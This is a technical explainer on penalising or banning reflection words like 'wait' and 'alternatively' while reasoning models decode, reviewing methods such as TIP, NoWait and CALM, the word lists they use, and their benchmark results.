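# Suppressing "wait" and "alternatively" while a reasoning model decodes

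## How a reasoning model picks its next word, and what "wait" signals

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought in ordinary text before its final answer. It restates the problem, tries a calculation, sometimes finds a mistake, and continues until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning and starts the answer. OpenAI's o1 brought this kind of model to wide attention in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download, followed in January 2025.

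Certain words recur where the reasoning changes direction. "Wait", "hmm" and "but" often introduce a check or a doubt, and "alternatively" often introduces a new approach. Papers call them reflection tokens, thinking tokens or triggers. A plainer name is reflection words, and the ones that introduce a new approach are switching words.

Since January 2025, researchers have made words like "wait" and "alternatively" rarer as the model writes, without retraining it. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lowered the odds of switching words so that models would stay longer with a good approach. Others later banned a wider list of words outright to shorten the reasoning. Both methods act at the step that turns the model's scores into a next word.

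### From scores to a word

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary, which in current models usually has more than a hundred thousand entries. At each step the network processes everything so far, including its own earlier reasoning, and outputs one number for every entry in the vocabulary. That number is the token's logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

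$$P(x_t = v \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(z_{t,v})}{\sum_{v'} \exp(z_{t,v'})}$$

Here $z_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The program that runs the model draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next step. This loop is called decoding.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model has just finished a line of algebra. The table shows invented logits, then the effects of a penalty, which subtracts 3 from the logit of "Wait", and a ban, which sets that logit so low that the program effectively never samples the token.

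| Token | Logit | Probability | With a penalty of 3 on "Wait" | With a ban on "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| So | 2.0 | 57.4% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Wait | 1.5 | 34.8% | 2.6% | 0% |
| Alternatively | 0.0 | 7.8% | 11.6% | 11.9% |

The probability "Wait" lost went automatically to the other tokens, in proportion to the probability they already had. "So" is still about 7.4 times as likely as "Alternatively", but "Alternatively" is more likely than before. Penalising only one reflection word therefore makes the others more likely.

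A penalty of 3 divides the odds of "Wait" by about 20, whatever their starting value. That matters a lot when the probabilities are close, as they are here, but very little when "Wait" is far more likely than any other word. If the logit of "Wait" had been 10, the program would still have picked it more than 99% of the time after the penalty. A ban stops the program from picking "Wait" however high its logit is.

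Sampling settings can change the penalty's effect. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a high temperature flattens the probabilities and a low one sharpens them. At temperature 0, the program takes the token with the highest logit, which in the example is "So" with or without the penalty. The top_p setting keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. After the penalty, "So" and "Alternatively" together cover 97.4%, so with top_p at 0.95 the mild penalty effectively bans "Wait" for that step.

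### A useful "wait" and a needless one

A shop cuts the price of an 80-euro coat by 25% and then raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? Both of the following traces for this simple problem are invented illustrations.

> *Illustration 1.* Taking off 25% and adding 25% cancel out, so the price goes back to 80. Wait, the rise applies to the lower price. The lower price is 60 and a quarter of that is 15, so the coat costs 75.

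> *Illustration 2.* 25% of 80 is 20, so the price drops to 60. 25% of 60 is 15, so it rises to 75. Wait, let me check that. 80 × 0.75 = 60 and 60 × 1.25 = 75. Yes, 75.

Cutting the first trace at "Wait" leaves the wrong answer, 80, while cutting the second at the same word removes nearly half the text and still leaves the right answer. The token is the same in both traces, so a decoding rule that lowers its logit everywhere makes it less likely in both.

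Real traces show the same split. *CyclicReflex* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) prints one in which a small model works out the arcsine of −1/2, writes "Wait, let me double-check" and confirms −π/6. On a circular seating problem, the model wrote "Wait, no" about its own counting, used 32 reflection words in all and got the right answer. With a penalty in place, it continued with "Now, I need to find", used only 11 reflection words and got the problem wrong. One pair of runs shows that this happens, but not how often.

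Researchers have also tried adding "Wait" instead of suppressing it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) blocked the marker that ends the reasoning and appended "Wait" in its place. This raised their model's score on a competition mathematics test from 50% to 57% before the gains flattened out. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) later found the effect inconsistent, with s1's performance rising on the fourth added "Wait" and falling on the fifth.

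### Underthinking and overthinking

Wang and colleagues introduced the term *underthinking* for leaving a promising approach before working it through. To measure it, they first split responses into *thoughts*, stretches of reasoning that each follow one approach. They had another language model find phrases such as "alternatively" and judge whether each one marked a real change of approach. One response from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, contained 25 thoughts. They judged that the first thought could have solved the problem, but the model dropped it after 411 tokens, wrote roughly 7,270 more and ended with a guess.

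Their underthinking score turns this kind of waste into a number: the share of a wrong response's tokens that come after its first correct thought, averaged over all the wrong responses in a test. For a single wrong response of $L$ tokens, whose first correct thought ends at token $C$, the share is

$$\frac{L - C}{L}$$

The response above scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.946. A wrong response with no correct thought scores zero, because the model had none to abandon.

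The score depends on judging accurately whether an abandoned thought was correct. Wang and colleagues gave two other reasoning models the right answer and counted a thought as correct if either model was fully confident that it led to that answer. In a test on 90 thoughts, this method recognised 82.9% of the correct ones and 81.8% of the incorrect ones. Its errors weaken one of the paper's main findings, that over 70% of wrong responses contain at least one correct thought. If the errors were independent, a method that wrongly passes 18% of incorrect thoughts would pass at least one out of ten incorrect thoughts about 87% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, but the 70% figure is likely too high.

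They also report that reasoning models used 225% more tokens in wrong responses than in right ones, and switched thoughts 418% more often. Underthinking could explain this, but so could problem difficulty, because hard problems may cause both more switching and more errors. The same paper shows that switching rises with difficulty.

A model *overthinks* when it keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped helping. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for shortening reasoning, describes models that write out a full chain of thought for "What is 2 + 3?" or spend more than twenty steps on a problem that needs three. It also describes models that repeatedly doubt themselves, returning to an intermediate result they have no good reason to question. The best evidence that some of this text is unnecessary comes from early exit, which means forcing the model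 to stop reasoning and answer at once. The survey reports that these answers are often as accurate as answers given after the full chain of thought.

So a model can abandon its reasoning too soon or drag it out too long, and researchers blame the same words for both. "Alternatively" is how the model usually leaves an approach, and "wait" is how it usually begins another check. The hoped-for benefits differ, though. If underthinking is the trouble, fewer switching words should raise accuracy on hard problems, and the reasoning might even get longer within each thought. If overthinking is the trouble, accuracy should stay where it is while the token count falls. Neither diagnosis allows for the first coat example, where the word opens the correction that saves the answer. (Usage is loose here. Fan and colleagues also count stopping too early as underthinking, and a penalty on reflection words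 would presumably make that worse.)

### Learned from rewards or copied from a teacher

Some models learn to reason, and to use reflection words such as "wait", through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes the successful kinds of text more likely. In the survey's description of models like R1, the reward depends on rules about accuracy and format, so it doesn't directly reward the word "wait". The word becomes more common if the attempts that contain it tend to end in right answers. It can also persist without helping much, since a reward for accuracy alone doesn't penalize wasted tokens.

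A distilled model, usually a smaller one, learns to imitate reasoning that a stronger model wrote, including where that model put "wait". Muennighoff and colleagues made s1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, and their grader judged 53.6% of the examples correct. DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size learned from 800,000 examples and scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for its teacher, R1.

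Much of the teacher's ability clearly carries over to the student. It's less clear that the student also learns when a check is worth making, and one might guess that a distilled model writes more checks even when they aren't needed. Comparing R1 with its students isn't enough to test this, because R1 is also about twenty times larger than the 32-billion-parameter version. Models also can't always be sorted into distilled and reinforcement-trained, because developers can apply reinforcement learning to a distilled model, and the developers of QwQ-32B-Preview did not disclose its training method.

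### The tests

Most of the experiments use the same four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Problems | Content | Worth of one problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | US high-school competition mathematics | 2.5 points |
| AIME | 30 a year | A harder competition for strong AMC entrants; every answer is an integer from 0 to 999 | 3.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | Competition mathematics at five levels of difficulty | 0.2 points |
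| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology | 0.5 points |

The last column matters because several claims about suppression are based on differences of a few points. The gain from 50% to 57% on the 2024 AIME in *s1* amounts to two more problems out of 30.

Accuracy is usually measured by pass@1, the share of sampled answers that are correct. If a model answers a problem 16 times and gets it right 12 times, that problem contributes 0.75 to the average. Repeated sampling reduces the randomness from individual runs, but each year's AIME still has only a small number of problems, so a method tuned on one year's exam may not do as well on the next.

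The measure of compute is the token count, the average number of tokens the model generates per problem. It means little without the accuracy, since a model that stops before solving the problem also generates fewer tokens. Counts for different model families aren't directly comparable, because their tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

### Who can reach the logits

Penalising or banning a word means changing its logit at every step while the model is reasoning. With an open-weight model, this takes a few lines of code in the decoding loop. Users of commercial models can use only the controls that the provider's interface exposes.

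OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of its programming interfaces, includes a parameter called logit_bias that could in principle suppress "wait" and "alternatively". It adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling, and a value of −100 should ban a token. However, according to the reference, support for parameters can differ for newer reasoning models. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, lists logit_bias as unsupported with reasoning models in documentation that covers models up to GPT-5.5. Microsoft had the same restriction in July 2025.

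For the current generation, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top_p and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and the flagship GPT-6 Astra can't run with reasoning off. The guide doesn't mention logit_bias, which edits individual logits, but OpenAI probably doesn't allow it during reasoning either, given that it doesn't allow changes to temperature.

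Anthropic's Claude models have similar restrictions. According to AWS's *Extended thinking*, Claude's thinking mode on Amazon's Bedrock service can't be combined with changes to temperature, top_p or top_k (a setting that limits the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens). OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores all three.

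Customers can usually adjust the overall amount of reasoning. OpenAI has effort levels that run up to "max", and Anthropic's *Extended thinking* explains how to set a token budget on the Claude models that accept one. These controls may well shorten the reasoning, but they can't target "wait" specifically. Researchers who want to do that use open-weight models such as R1, QwQ and their distilled versions, and run the decoding themselves.

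## Which words are penalised, and how words become tokens

"Wait" and "alternatively" are obvious words to suppress. Beyond those the papers disagree, with lists that run from three words to seventeen.

Each chosen word usually has several versions in the tokenizer's vocabulary, because most tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it and distinguish upper from lower case. "Wait" at the start of a paragraph, " wait" in the middle of a sentence and "WAIT" are therefore different entries, and banning one leaves the others available.

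### NoWait's list

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, ban a wide list of reflection words from the start of the reasoning. They call the method NoWait. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who introduced underthinking.) To build the list, they ran QwQ-32B, an RL-trained reasoning model, 32 times on AIME 2025, split the text at blank lines and took the most frequent words. They describe the result as the 15 most frequent, but the list they print has 17. Grouped by their usual job, the words are:

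- doubt or surprise: "wait", "hmm", "oh", "ah", "maybe", "but", "however"
- a different approach: "alternatively", "alternative", "another", "other"
- checking: "check", "double-check", "verify", "again"
- neither of these in particular: "now", "any"

Some of these words have common, ordinary uses in mathematics, such as "any" in "for any integer n", "other" in "the other root", and "now", which often just introduces the next step. NoWait would also have blocked "Now, I need to find", the penalised model's continuation in the circular seating problem from *CyclicReflex*.

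They also test the method on AIME 2025. This overlap is a small flaw, because word counts don't reveal any answers and reasoning models probably use much the same reflection words on every mathematics exam, but it may still have affected the results. QwQ-32B's output shrank by 31% on AIME 2025 and by only 16% on AIME 2024, while the output of the two other models they tested on both exams shrank slightly less on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. A list fitted to QwQ-32B's habits on AIME 2025 would produce this pattern, but chance could also produce it.

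### From seventeen words to a set of tokens

The second step expands the list for each model. A program goes through the model's whole vocabulary and selects every token whose text contains a listed word:

$$K_{\text{model}} = \{v \in V : \text{some listed word } k \text{ is a substring of } v\}$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary. This finds "Wait", " wait" and "WAIT" without anyone having to type out the variants. It also finds tokens that have nothing to do with reflection. Wang, Feng and colleagues removed unreasonable matches by hand, and their example is "Ohio", which matches "oh". (The example also shows that the matching ignores capitals, since "Ohio" has no lowercase "oh" in it.)

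"Ohio" is one of the harmless cases, because a model solving an AIME problem rarely needs it. But the same rule also covers ordinary English words that the model needs all the time.

| Listed word | Some other words that contain it |
| --- | --- |
| now | know, known, unknown, snow |
| any | many, anything, company |
| but | distribute, attribute, button |
| other | otherwise, mother, brother |
| again | against |
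| oh | Ohio, John, ohm |
| ah | ahead, Utah |
| wait | waiting, Kuwait |

Common words such as "know" and "many" are almost certainly single tokens in any large vocabulary. If they stayed in the penalised set, the model couldn't easily write "we know that" or "how many ways", and a change in its accuracy or length might have little to do with reflection. If the manual filter removed them, NoWait is much closer to what its name suggests. The seventeen words don't fully define the intervention, because anyone repeating the experiment also has to make the same filtering decisions for every vocabulary, and two careful people could easily disagree about "otherwise" or "anything".

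Substring matching also makes part of the list redundant. Any token that contains "alternatively" also contains "alternative", and likewise "another" contains "other" and "double-check" contains "check". Fourteen of the strings therefore match every token that the full list matches.

The rule can also miss words. If a tokenizer has no single token for "Hmm" and builds it from "H" and "mm", neither piece contains "hmm", so neither goes into the set and the model can still write the word.

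Once the set is final, the program bans every token in it at every step.

### CALM's three words

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a much narrower list in *CALM*. Their method draws trial answers from the model on a side branch partway through its reasoning, and suppresses reflection words only after several trial answers in a row agree. To choose the words, they ran three reasoning models on five benchmarks and counted which words opened the reasoning steps. The top eight were "So", "Wait", "But", "Therefore", "Alternatively", "However", "Maybe" and "Hmm".

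They kept "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" because earlier work had linked these words to redundant reasoning. They left out the other five, which they thought helped steer the reasoning and keep it accurate.

"So" and "Therefore" are in the top eight of CALM's count, but not among NoWait's seventeen words. Wang, Feng and colleagues studied a single model, QwQ-32B, on a single exam, which may explain some of the difference, but it's hard to believe that the model rarely writes "so". They probably chose words for their meaning as well as their frequency.

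CALM replaces substring matching with an explicit list of spellings. "Wait" and "Alternatively" each appear in lower case, in all capitals and with an initial capital, which makes six strings. "Hmm" appears as an upper-case or lower-case h followed by one to twelve m's, which adds 24. Each of these 30 strings also appears with a space in front, for 60 in total. This scheme doesn't penalise "Kuwait" or anything else in the table above except the listed words themselves.

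The program then runs each string through the model's own tokenizer. If the string comes out as one token, that token is a target at every position. If it comes out as several, the program targets only the last one, and only when the text so far ends with the earlier ones. Writing $S$ for the set of listed strings as token sequences, the targets at position $t$ are

$$B_t = \{u_m : (u_1, \dots, u_m) \in S \text{ and the last } m-1 \text{ tokens were } u_1, \dots, u_{m-1}\}$$

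For a one-token string, $m$ is 1 and the second condition is empty, so the token is always in the set.

Suppose a tokenizer splits "Alternatively" into "Altern" and "atively". Banning "Altern" everywhere would also block "Alternating", which the model may need for a problem about alternating series, and banning "atively" everywhere could block "negatively". CALM's rule lets the model write "Altern" and blocks "atively" only at the step right after it. But by then the model has written half a word and has to finish it another way. It could write "Alternative", which isn't on CALM's list, and still suggest a new approach.

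This rule needs access to the decoding loop. OpenAI's logit_bias parameter biases a token the same way regardless of what came before it, so it couldn't block "atively" only after "Altern".

### Testing the words one at a time

Liu and colleagues also tested which words matter by banning them one at a time and in groups. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small distilled model, on MATH-500 and averaged the results over three runs. In every test, the ban began only after the trial answers agreed.

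| Words banned | Accuracy | Tokens | Change in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 92.33% | 3,847 | |
| Wait, Alternatively, Hmm | 92.27% | 2,843 | −26% |
| Wait, Alternatively | 92.00% | 2,896 | −25% |
| Wait, Hmm | 92.00% | 3,104 | −19% |
| Alternatively, Hmm | 92.53% | 3,577 | −7% |
| Wait | 92.20% | 3,042 | −21% |
| Alternatively | 92.33% | 3,501 | −9% |
| Hmm | 92.67% | 3,532 | −8% |
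| But | 91.40% | 3,255 | −15% |
| However | 91.40% | 3,464 | −10% |
| Maybe | 92.13% | 3,534 | −8% |
| So | 92.40% | 3,865 | +0.5% |
| Therefore | 91.87% | 4,000 | +4% |
| All eight | 90.13% | 3,316 | −14% |

Banning "wait" alone removes 805 tokens, about 80% of the 1,004 that banning all three words removes. Banning the other two words separately removes 346 and 315 tokens, so the three separate reductions add up to 1,466, more than the combined ban achieves. The reductions may overlap because the words are partly interchangeable, or because banning one of them already prevents a passage in which the others would have appeared.

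In the last row, adding five more words to the three-word ban unexpectedly makes the output 473 tokens longer and lowers accuracy by more than two points. "So" and "Therefore" usually introduce a conclusion, and banning either one alone does not shorten the output. A model without its usual ways of stating a conclusion may take longer to reach one. Liu and colleagues conclude that connectives help the reasoning, while the three reflection words are mostly unnecessary by this stage.

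The accuracy figures support this only weakly. Over three runs of 500 problems, or 1,500 answers, the model got one fewer right with the three-word ban than with unmodified decoding, 14 fewer with "But" banned, and 33 fewer with all eight words banned. In a separate comparison with the same model, apparently based on a single run, unmodified decoding scored 91.40%, the same as the score in the "But" row. With more than a dozen configurations, a few would probably drop by about a point through chance alone, though the loss from banning all eight words is harder to explain that way.

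The case against "But" also depends on how many tokens a point of accuracy is worth. Liu and colleagues combine the two in one score,

$$\text{accuracy} - 10 \ln\left(\frac{\text{tokens}}{10{,}000} + 1\right)$$

with accuracy in percentage points. Going from 3,847 tokens to 3,255 is worth about 0.44 points on this scale, so a loss of 0.93 points makes the ban on "But" a bad trade. If the true loss is a third of a point, the same ban is a good one. It saves more tokens than a ban on either "Alternatively" or "Hmm".

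I trust the token counts more than the accuracies for ranking the words, but they are noisy too. For example, banning "Alternatively" and "Hmm" together saved 270 tokens, fewer than banning either alone.

The test also applies only partly to NoWait, which bans "but" and "however" from the first token. In the test, the model could use every word until its trial answers had settled. A "but" that corrects an early mistake would usually have come before the ban began, so banning the word from the start may do more harm than this table suggests.

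### The same method with a different list

*ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to stop reasoning early and compares it with several existing methods, including NoWait. The rerun of NoWait used eight words: "wait", "hmm", "hmmm", "but", "however", "check", "verify" and "alternatively". Seven of these come from the original NoWait list, and the other ten words on that list were left out.

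| Words | NoWait | Rerun in ThinkBrake | CALM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wait, hmm, alternatively | listed | listed | listed |
| but, however, check, verify | listed | listed | not listed |
| maybe, oh, ah, alternative, another, other, double-check, again, now, any | listed | not listed | not listed |

The words missing from the shorter list include "now", "any" and "other", which are the most likely to interfere with ordinary mathematics, so the shorter list should interfere less. "Hmmm" is an odd addition because the original substring rule already matches it through "hmm". Song and colleagues may have converted words to tokens differently.

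Accuracy on AIME fell more in their rerun than in the original paper, though one would expect a gentler list to cause smaller losses. But they also gave most of their models half the original token budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the words. Two results for "NoWait" can therefore come from two different interventions.

### Learning the list from a reward

All of these lists start from someone's idea of what a reflection word is. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) instead learn one number for every token in the vocabulary and add it to that token's logit at every step. The numbers don't change with the context, so this works like a constant penalty, except that it can also make tokens more likely.

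The learning needs only sampled text, the probabilities of the sampled tokens and a reward. For shorter answers, the reward is the logarithm of $T/L$, where $L$ is the length of the response and $T$ is the maximum length. They sample many responses, pick random positions in them and compute a score for each token $v$:

$$\hat{Z}(v) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i \,:\, x_i = v} \frac{(T/L_i)^{1/\tau}}{p_i}$$

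The sum runs over the sampled positions where $v$ appeared, $M$ is the total number of sampled positions, $L_i$ is the length of the response containing position $i$, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to $v$ there. Dividing by $p_i$ stops tokens from scoring well just because they are common. The parameter $\tau$ controls how much extra weight short responses get. At 0.7, the value used for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a response of 256 tokens has about seven times the weight of one with 1,024. The bias for a token is $\log(\alpha + \hat{Z}(v))$ minus a constant, where $\alpha$ is a small number that keeps rare tokens from getting extreme values.

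For Llama on the MATH problems, the tokens that became less likely include a group of 26 for checking, verification and self-correction. The drop was especially large for " Check". They also include a large group of connectives, such as " But", " Also" and " And". The procedure started with no word list, but it still made some of the words NoWait bans less likely.

With the bias on, 4,164 tokens appeared in Llama's output, and 4,023 of them (about 97%) became less likely, so the fact that " But" was among them is almost no evidence on its own. The size of the shift is more informative. Checking words became about 27% less likely on average when they appeared, compared with about 9% for the connectives. Both shifts are far smaller than the effect of a ban, or even of a penalty of 3.

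"Alternative" and "Alternate" became more likely without a leading space, while " Alternate" with one became less likely. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the first two may serve as short labels and that the third tends to open an additional solution. But some learned values are clearly accidents of the data. The biggest increase went to "Personal", which has no obvious connection with brevity.

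The reward ignores whether the answer is right. Cohen and colleagues consider accuracy only afterwards, when they keep the settings that preserve it on validation problems. A checking word can therefore lose probability just because more text tends to follow it, and they warn that the method may suppress useful verification along with padding. When they rewarded correct answers instead, "Check" without a leading space became more likely, while " However" and " Therefore" became less likely. The decrease for these two connectives seems hard to reconcile with CALM's view of connectives, although Llama was writing ordinary worked solutions here rather than long chains of thought.

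Average response length fell modestly, from 941 tokens to 864 for Llama and from 316 to 299 for Google's Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3-4B, the only one of the three that can write long reasoning, stayed at 1,018. But the test capped responses at 1,024 tokens, and Song and colleagues measured an average of 5,250 for the same model on MATH-500. Most of its responses must have reached the limit with or without the bias, so the experiment couldn't have shown much shortening in the model where reflection words matter most.

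## A temporary penalty on changing approach

The earliest of these interventions, and one of the narrowest, was the thought switching penalty (TIP), which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2025. It lowered the logits of switching words such as "alternatively", but only for a limited stretch at the start of each thought. The researchers wanted the model to solve more hard problems, not to give shorter answers. They published the study later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and released their code.

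TIP can only help if at least some of the approaches a model drops would have worked.

### Were the dropped approaches any good?

A model that switches often in its wrong answers might be abandoning good approaches, or it might not understand the problem and be moving from one bad idea to the next. A penalty on switching could help a model that abandons good approaches, but it would keep a confused model on each bad idea for longer. Wang and colleagues' finding that wrong answers are longer and contain more switches fits both explanations.

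To tell the two apart, they used Llama-3.3-70B to separate the thoughts and two distilled versions of R1, with 70 and 32 billion parameters, to judge each one. They prompted the judges to carry each thought through to the answer.

This test is lenient because the judges are strong solvers that already know the answer. They may be able to reach it from almost any sensible opening, including one where QwQ-32B-Preview would have got stuck. The check that found the judges about 82% accurate used the last thought of each response, but the claim about underthinking is mostly about early thoughts.

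Wang and colleagues also report that in more than half of the wrong responses with at least one correct thought, over 10% of the thoughts were correct. The judges' error rate weakens this finding too, because on average they would mark about 18% of the thoughts as correct in a response that has no correct ones.

A more direct test is to make the model finish a thought that it dropped. In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model only an olympiad problem and one thought from its own earlier response. They nearly banned words such as "wait", "but" and "however" so that the model had to continue in one direction, and kept the thought if the continuation reached the right answer. Between 11.6% and 13.8% of thoughts, depending on the model, passed this test and a length limit. The responses had at least twelve thoughts on average, so almost two thoughts per response were usable.

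That's better evidence that models drop approaches they could have finished. A comparison run from the problem alone would make it stronger, because the model might solve an easy problem from any starting point. The figures also combine right and wrong responses, and in a right response a dropped approach only wastes tokens.

The underthinking score is the share of a wrong response's tokens that come after its first correct thought. It has a related weakness when few responses are wrong. On AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues first reported scores of 65.0% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 37.0% for R1, and took R1's lower score as a sign that its reasoning stays focused even when it fails. R1 solved 22 of the 30 problems (73.3%) in that analysis, so its score was an average over only eight wrong responses.

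Their later experiments used 32 responses per problem, which allows a check. They averaged the score over all responses and counted correct ones as zero, so dividing by the share of wrong responses recovers the original score. This gives about 56% for R1 (14.6 / 0.262) and about 66% for QwQ-32B-Preview (40.6 / 0.617). R1 still does better, but by 10 points instead of 28.

### The formula

TIP lowers the logit $z_{t,v}$ of token $v$ at position $t$ to

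$$z_{t,v} - \alpha \quad \text{whenever } v \in W \text{ and } t - s < \beta$$

and leaves every other logit alone. Here $W$ is the set of switching tokens, $s$ is the position where the current thought began, $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty and $\beta$ is its duration in tokens. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 600$, the program subtracts 3 from the logit of "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of a thought and then leaves it alone until the next thought begins. If either number is zero, decoding is unchanged.

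The program has to detect when a new thought begins, and it can't pause to run a 70-billion-parameter judge. The obvious rule is to restart the count whenever the model writes a switching word. Under that rule, an "alternatively" that doesn't really change the approach also triggers the penalty for another 600 tokens.

If the switching words together have probability $p$ before the penalty, their probability afterwards is

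$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-\alpha}}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\alpha}}$$

The effect depends on where the probability started:

| Probability before | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 5$ | $\alpha = 10$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 0.29% | 0.002% |
| 95% | 48.6% | 11.3% | 0.09% |
| 99% | 83.1% | 40.0% | 0.45% |

So a penalty of 3 nearly eliminates switches that were only possible, while switches that were almost certain still happen about half the time or more. This is the main appeal of a finite penalty. If a model's confidence in switching reflects how badly the current approach is going, the penalty removes unnecessary switches and allows necessary ones. TIP assumes that confidence does reflect this, which may not be true.

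The effect also builds up over a thought. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thought has ten places where the model could switch approach within 600 tokens, and that the model would switch at each with a probability of 30%. Without the penalty, the model has a 3% chance of not switching at any of them. With a penalty of 3, the chance is 81%.

The penalty was probably harsher than the table shows, because Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 with top_p at 0.95. If the program subtracts the penalty before dividing by the temperature, as decoding software usually does, a penalty of 3 becomes 3/0.7, or about 4.3, and divides the odds by 73. A switching word that would have a 30% chance at that temperature without the penalty then falls to 0.6%, and top_p will often remove it. A word at 95% falls to about 21% and can still be sampled.

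### Choosing the strength and the duration

Wang and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 3, 5, 10, 20 and 30 with durations of 300, 400, 500, 600 and 700 tokens, using QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 problems from AIME 2022 and 2023. The best of the 25 combinations, a strength of 3 for 600 tokens, scored 39.8%. They used it in all later experiments, including those on other models.

They describe accuracy as generally rising with the strength of the penalty before levelling off or falling, but the best result came at the weakest strength they tried, so an even weaker penalty might have done better. At a strength of 3, extending the penalty from 300 to 600 tokens raised accuracy from 35.2% to 39.8%, while at a strength of 20, any duration beyond 300 tokens lowered it.

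A sensible interpretation is that a mild penalty can stay in place for a long time, but a near-ban needs to end fairly soon. The penalty is a near-ban at any strength of 10 or more, so three of the five strengths are almost the same intervention. But on 60 problems, the rise from 35.2% to 39.8% amounts to fewer than three problems, and the best of 25 noisy results will usually look better than it is. The 39.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well TIP works. The results on AIME 2024 are more useful because Wang and colleagues didn't tune on that exam.

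### Results on AIME 2024

The table gives results without and with the intervention, averaged over 32 responses per problem. The last row is a control in which R1 was instructed to persist, without the penalty.

| Model | Pass@1 | Solved at least once in 16 tries | Switching words per response | Mean gap between them, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, TIP | 38.3% → 44.1% | 62.7% → 74.0% | 16.1 → 13.9 | 460 → 516 |
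| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, TIP | 61.4% → 64.1% | 81.7% → 83.0% | 8.2 → 4.5 | 820 → 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-R1, TIP | 73.8% → 74.8% | 89.8% → 89.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 | 580 → 942 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompt only | 73.8% → 72.4% | 89.8% → 89.8% | 13.8 → 12.0 | 580 → 520 |

Accuracy rose for all three models with TIP, but two of the gains could be chance. With 960 answers per model both with and without TIP, the difference between the two averages has a standard error from random sampling of at most about 2.2 points. QwQ-32B-Preview's gain of 5.8 points is well above that. The distilled model's gain of 2.7 points could be chance, and R1's gain of 1.0 point, about a third of a problem, easily could be.

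Averaging over 32 responses was clearly worthwhile. In the earlier analysis, which appears to use one response per problem, QwQ-32B-Preview scored 46.7% on the same exam without any penalty, higher than its 32-response average with TIP.

The third column shows that with TIP, the share of problems QwQ-32B-Preview could solve at least once in 16 tries rose by 11 points, or more than three problems. So the penalty led to right answers on problems where they had been rare or absent, as well as making the model more reliable on problems it already solved some of the time. R1 shows no similar gain, but it had only about three unsolved problems left.

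Wang and colleagues also combined TIP with *self-consistency*, which takes the most common answer among several responses. With 16 responses, TIP raised accuracy from 44.6% to 53.9% for QwQ-32B-Preview, from 68.9% to 72.3% for the distilled model and from 79.7% to 82.1% for R1. These gains are larger than for single answers, possibly because on a few problems TIP made the right answer slightly more common than the leading wrong one, which is enough to change the result of the vote. But these figures come from resampling the same 32 responses, so they don't independently confirm the main result.

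Another way of using several responses is to take the shortest, which Wang and colleagues call laconic decoding. Without TIP, the shortest of four responses from QwQ-32B-Preview was right 47.0% of the time. This was more accurate than a single response with TIP, but it required generating four times as many responses. With 16 responses, adding TIP to laconic decoding raised accuracy by 0.4 points for the distilled model and 0.1 points for R1. TIP and a preference for short responses may fix some of the same failures.

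In the prompt control, Wang and colleagues told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. R1 wrote slightly fewer switching words, and its accuracy fell by 1.4 points, which is within the noise. They conclude that making the model persist requires intervening at the token level. But the prompt is a poor test of that conclusion because it also included instructions to keep responses brief and ask for clarification. The instructions to be brief and to persist could easily have interfered with each other.

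### Did TIP work by reducing underthinking?

Wang and colleagues attribute the rise in accuracy to TIP keeping the model on each approach for longer. Switching words did become rarer and farther apart, but larger reductions did not consistently come with larger gains in accuracy. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 14% fewer switching words and gained 5.8 points, while R1 wrote 59% fewer and gained 1.0. On GPQA Diamond, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote 65% fewer and gained 1.5.

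This doesn't refute the explanation. Wang and colleagues also found that the wrong responses of more advanced models contain fewer correct thoughts, so R1 may have had fewer to recover. A few switches at critical moments could also matter more than the total number of switches. Still, it is surprising that the biggest change in behaviour didn't bring the biggest gain.

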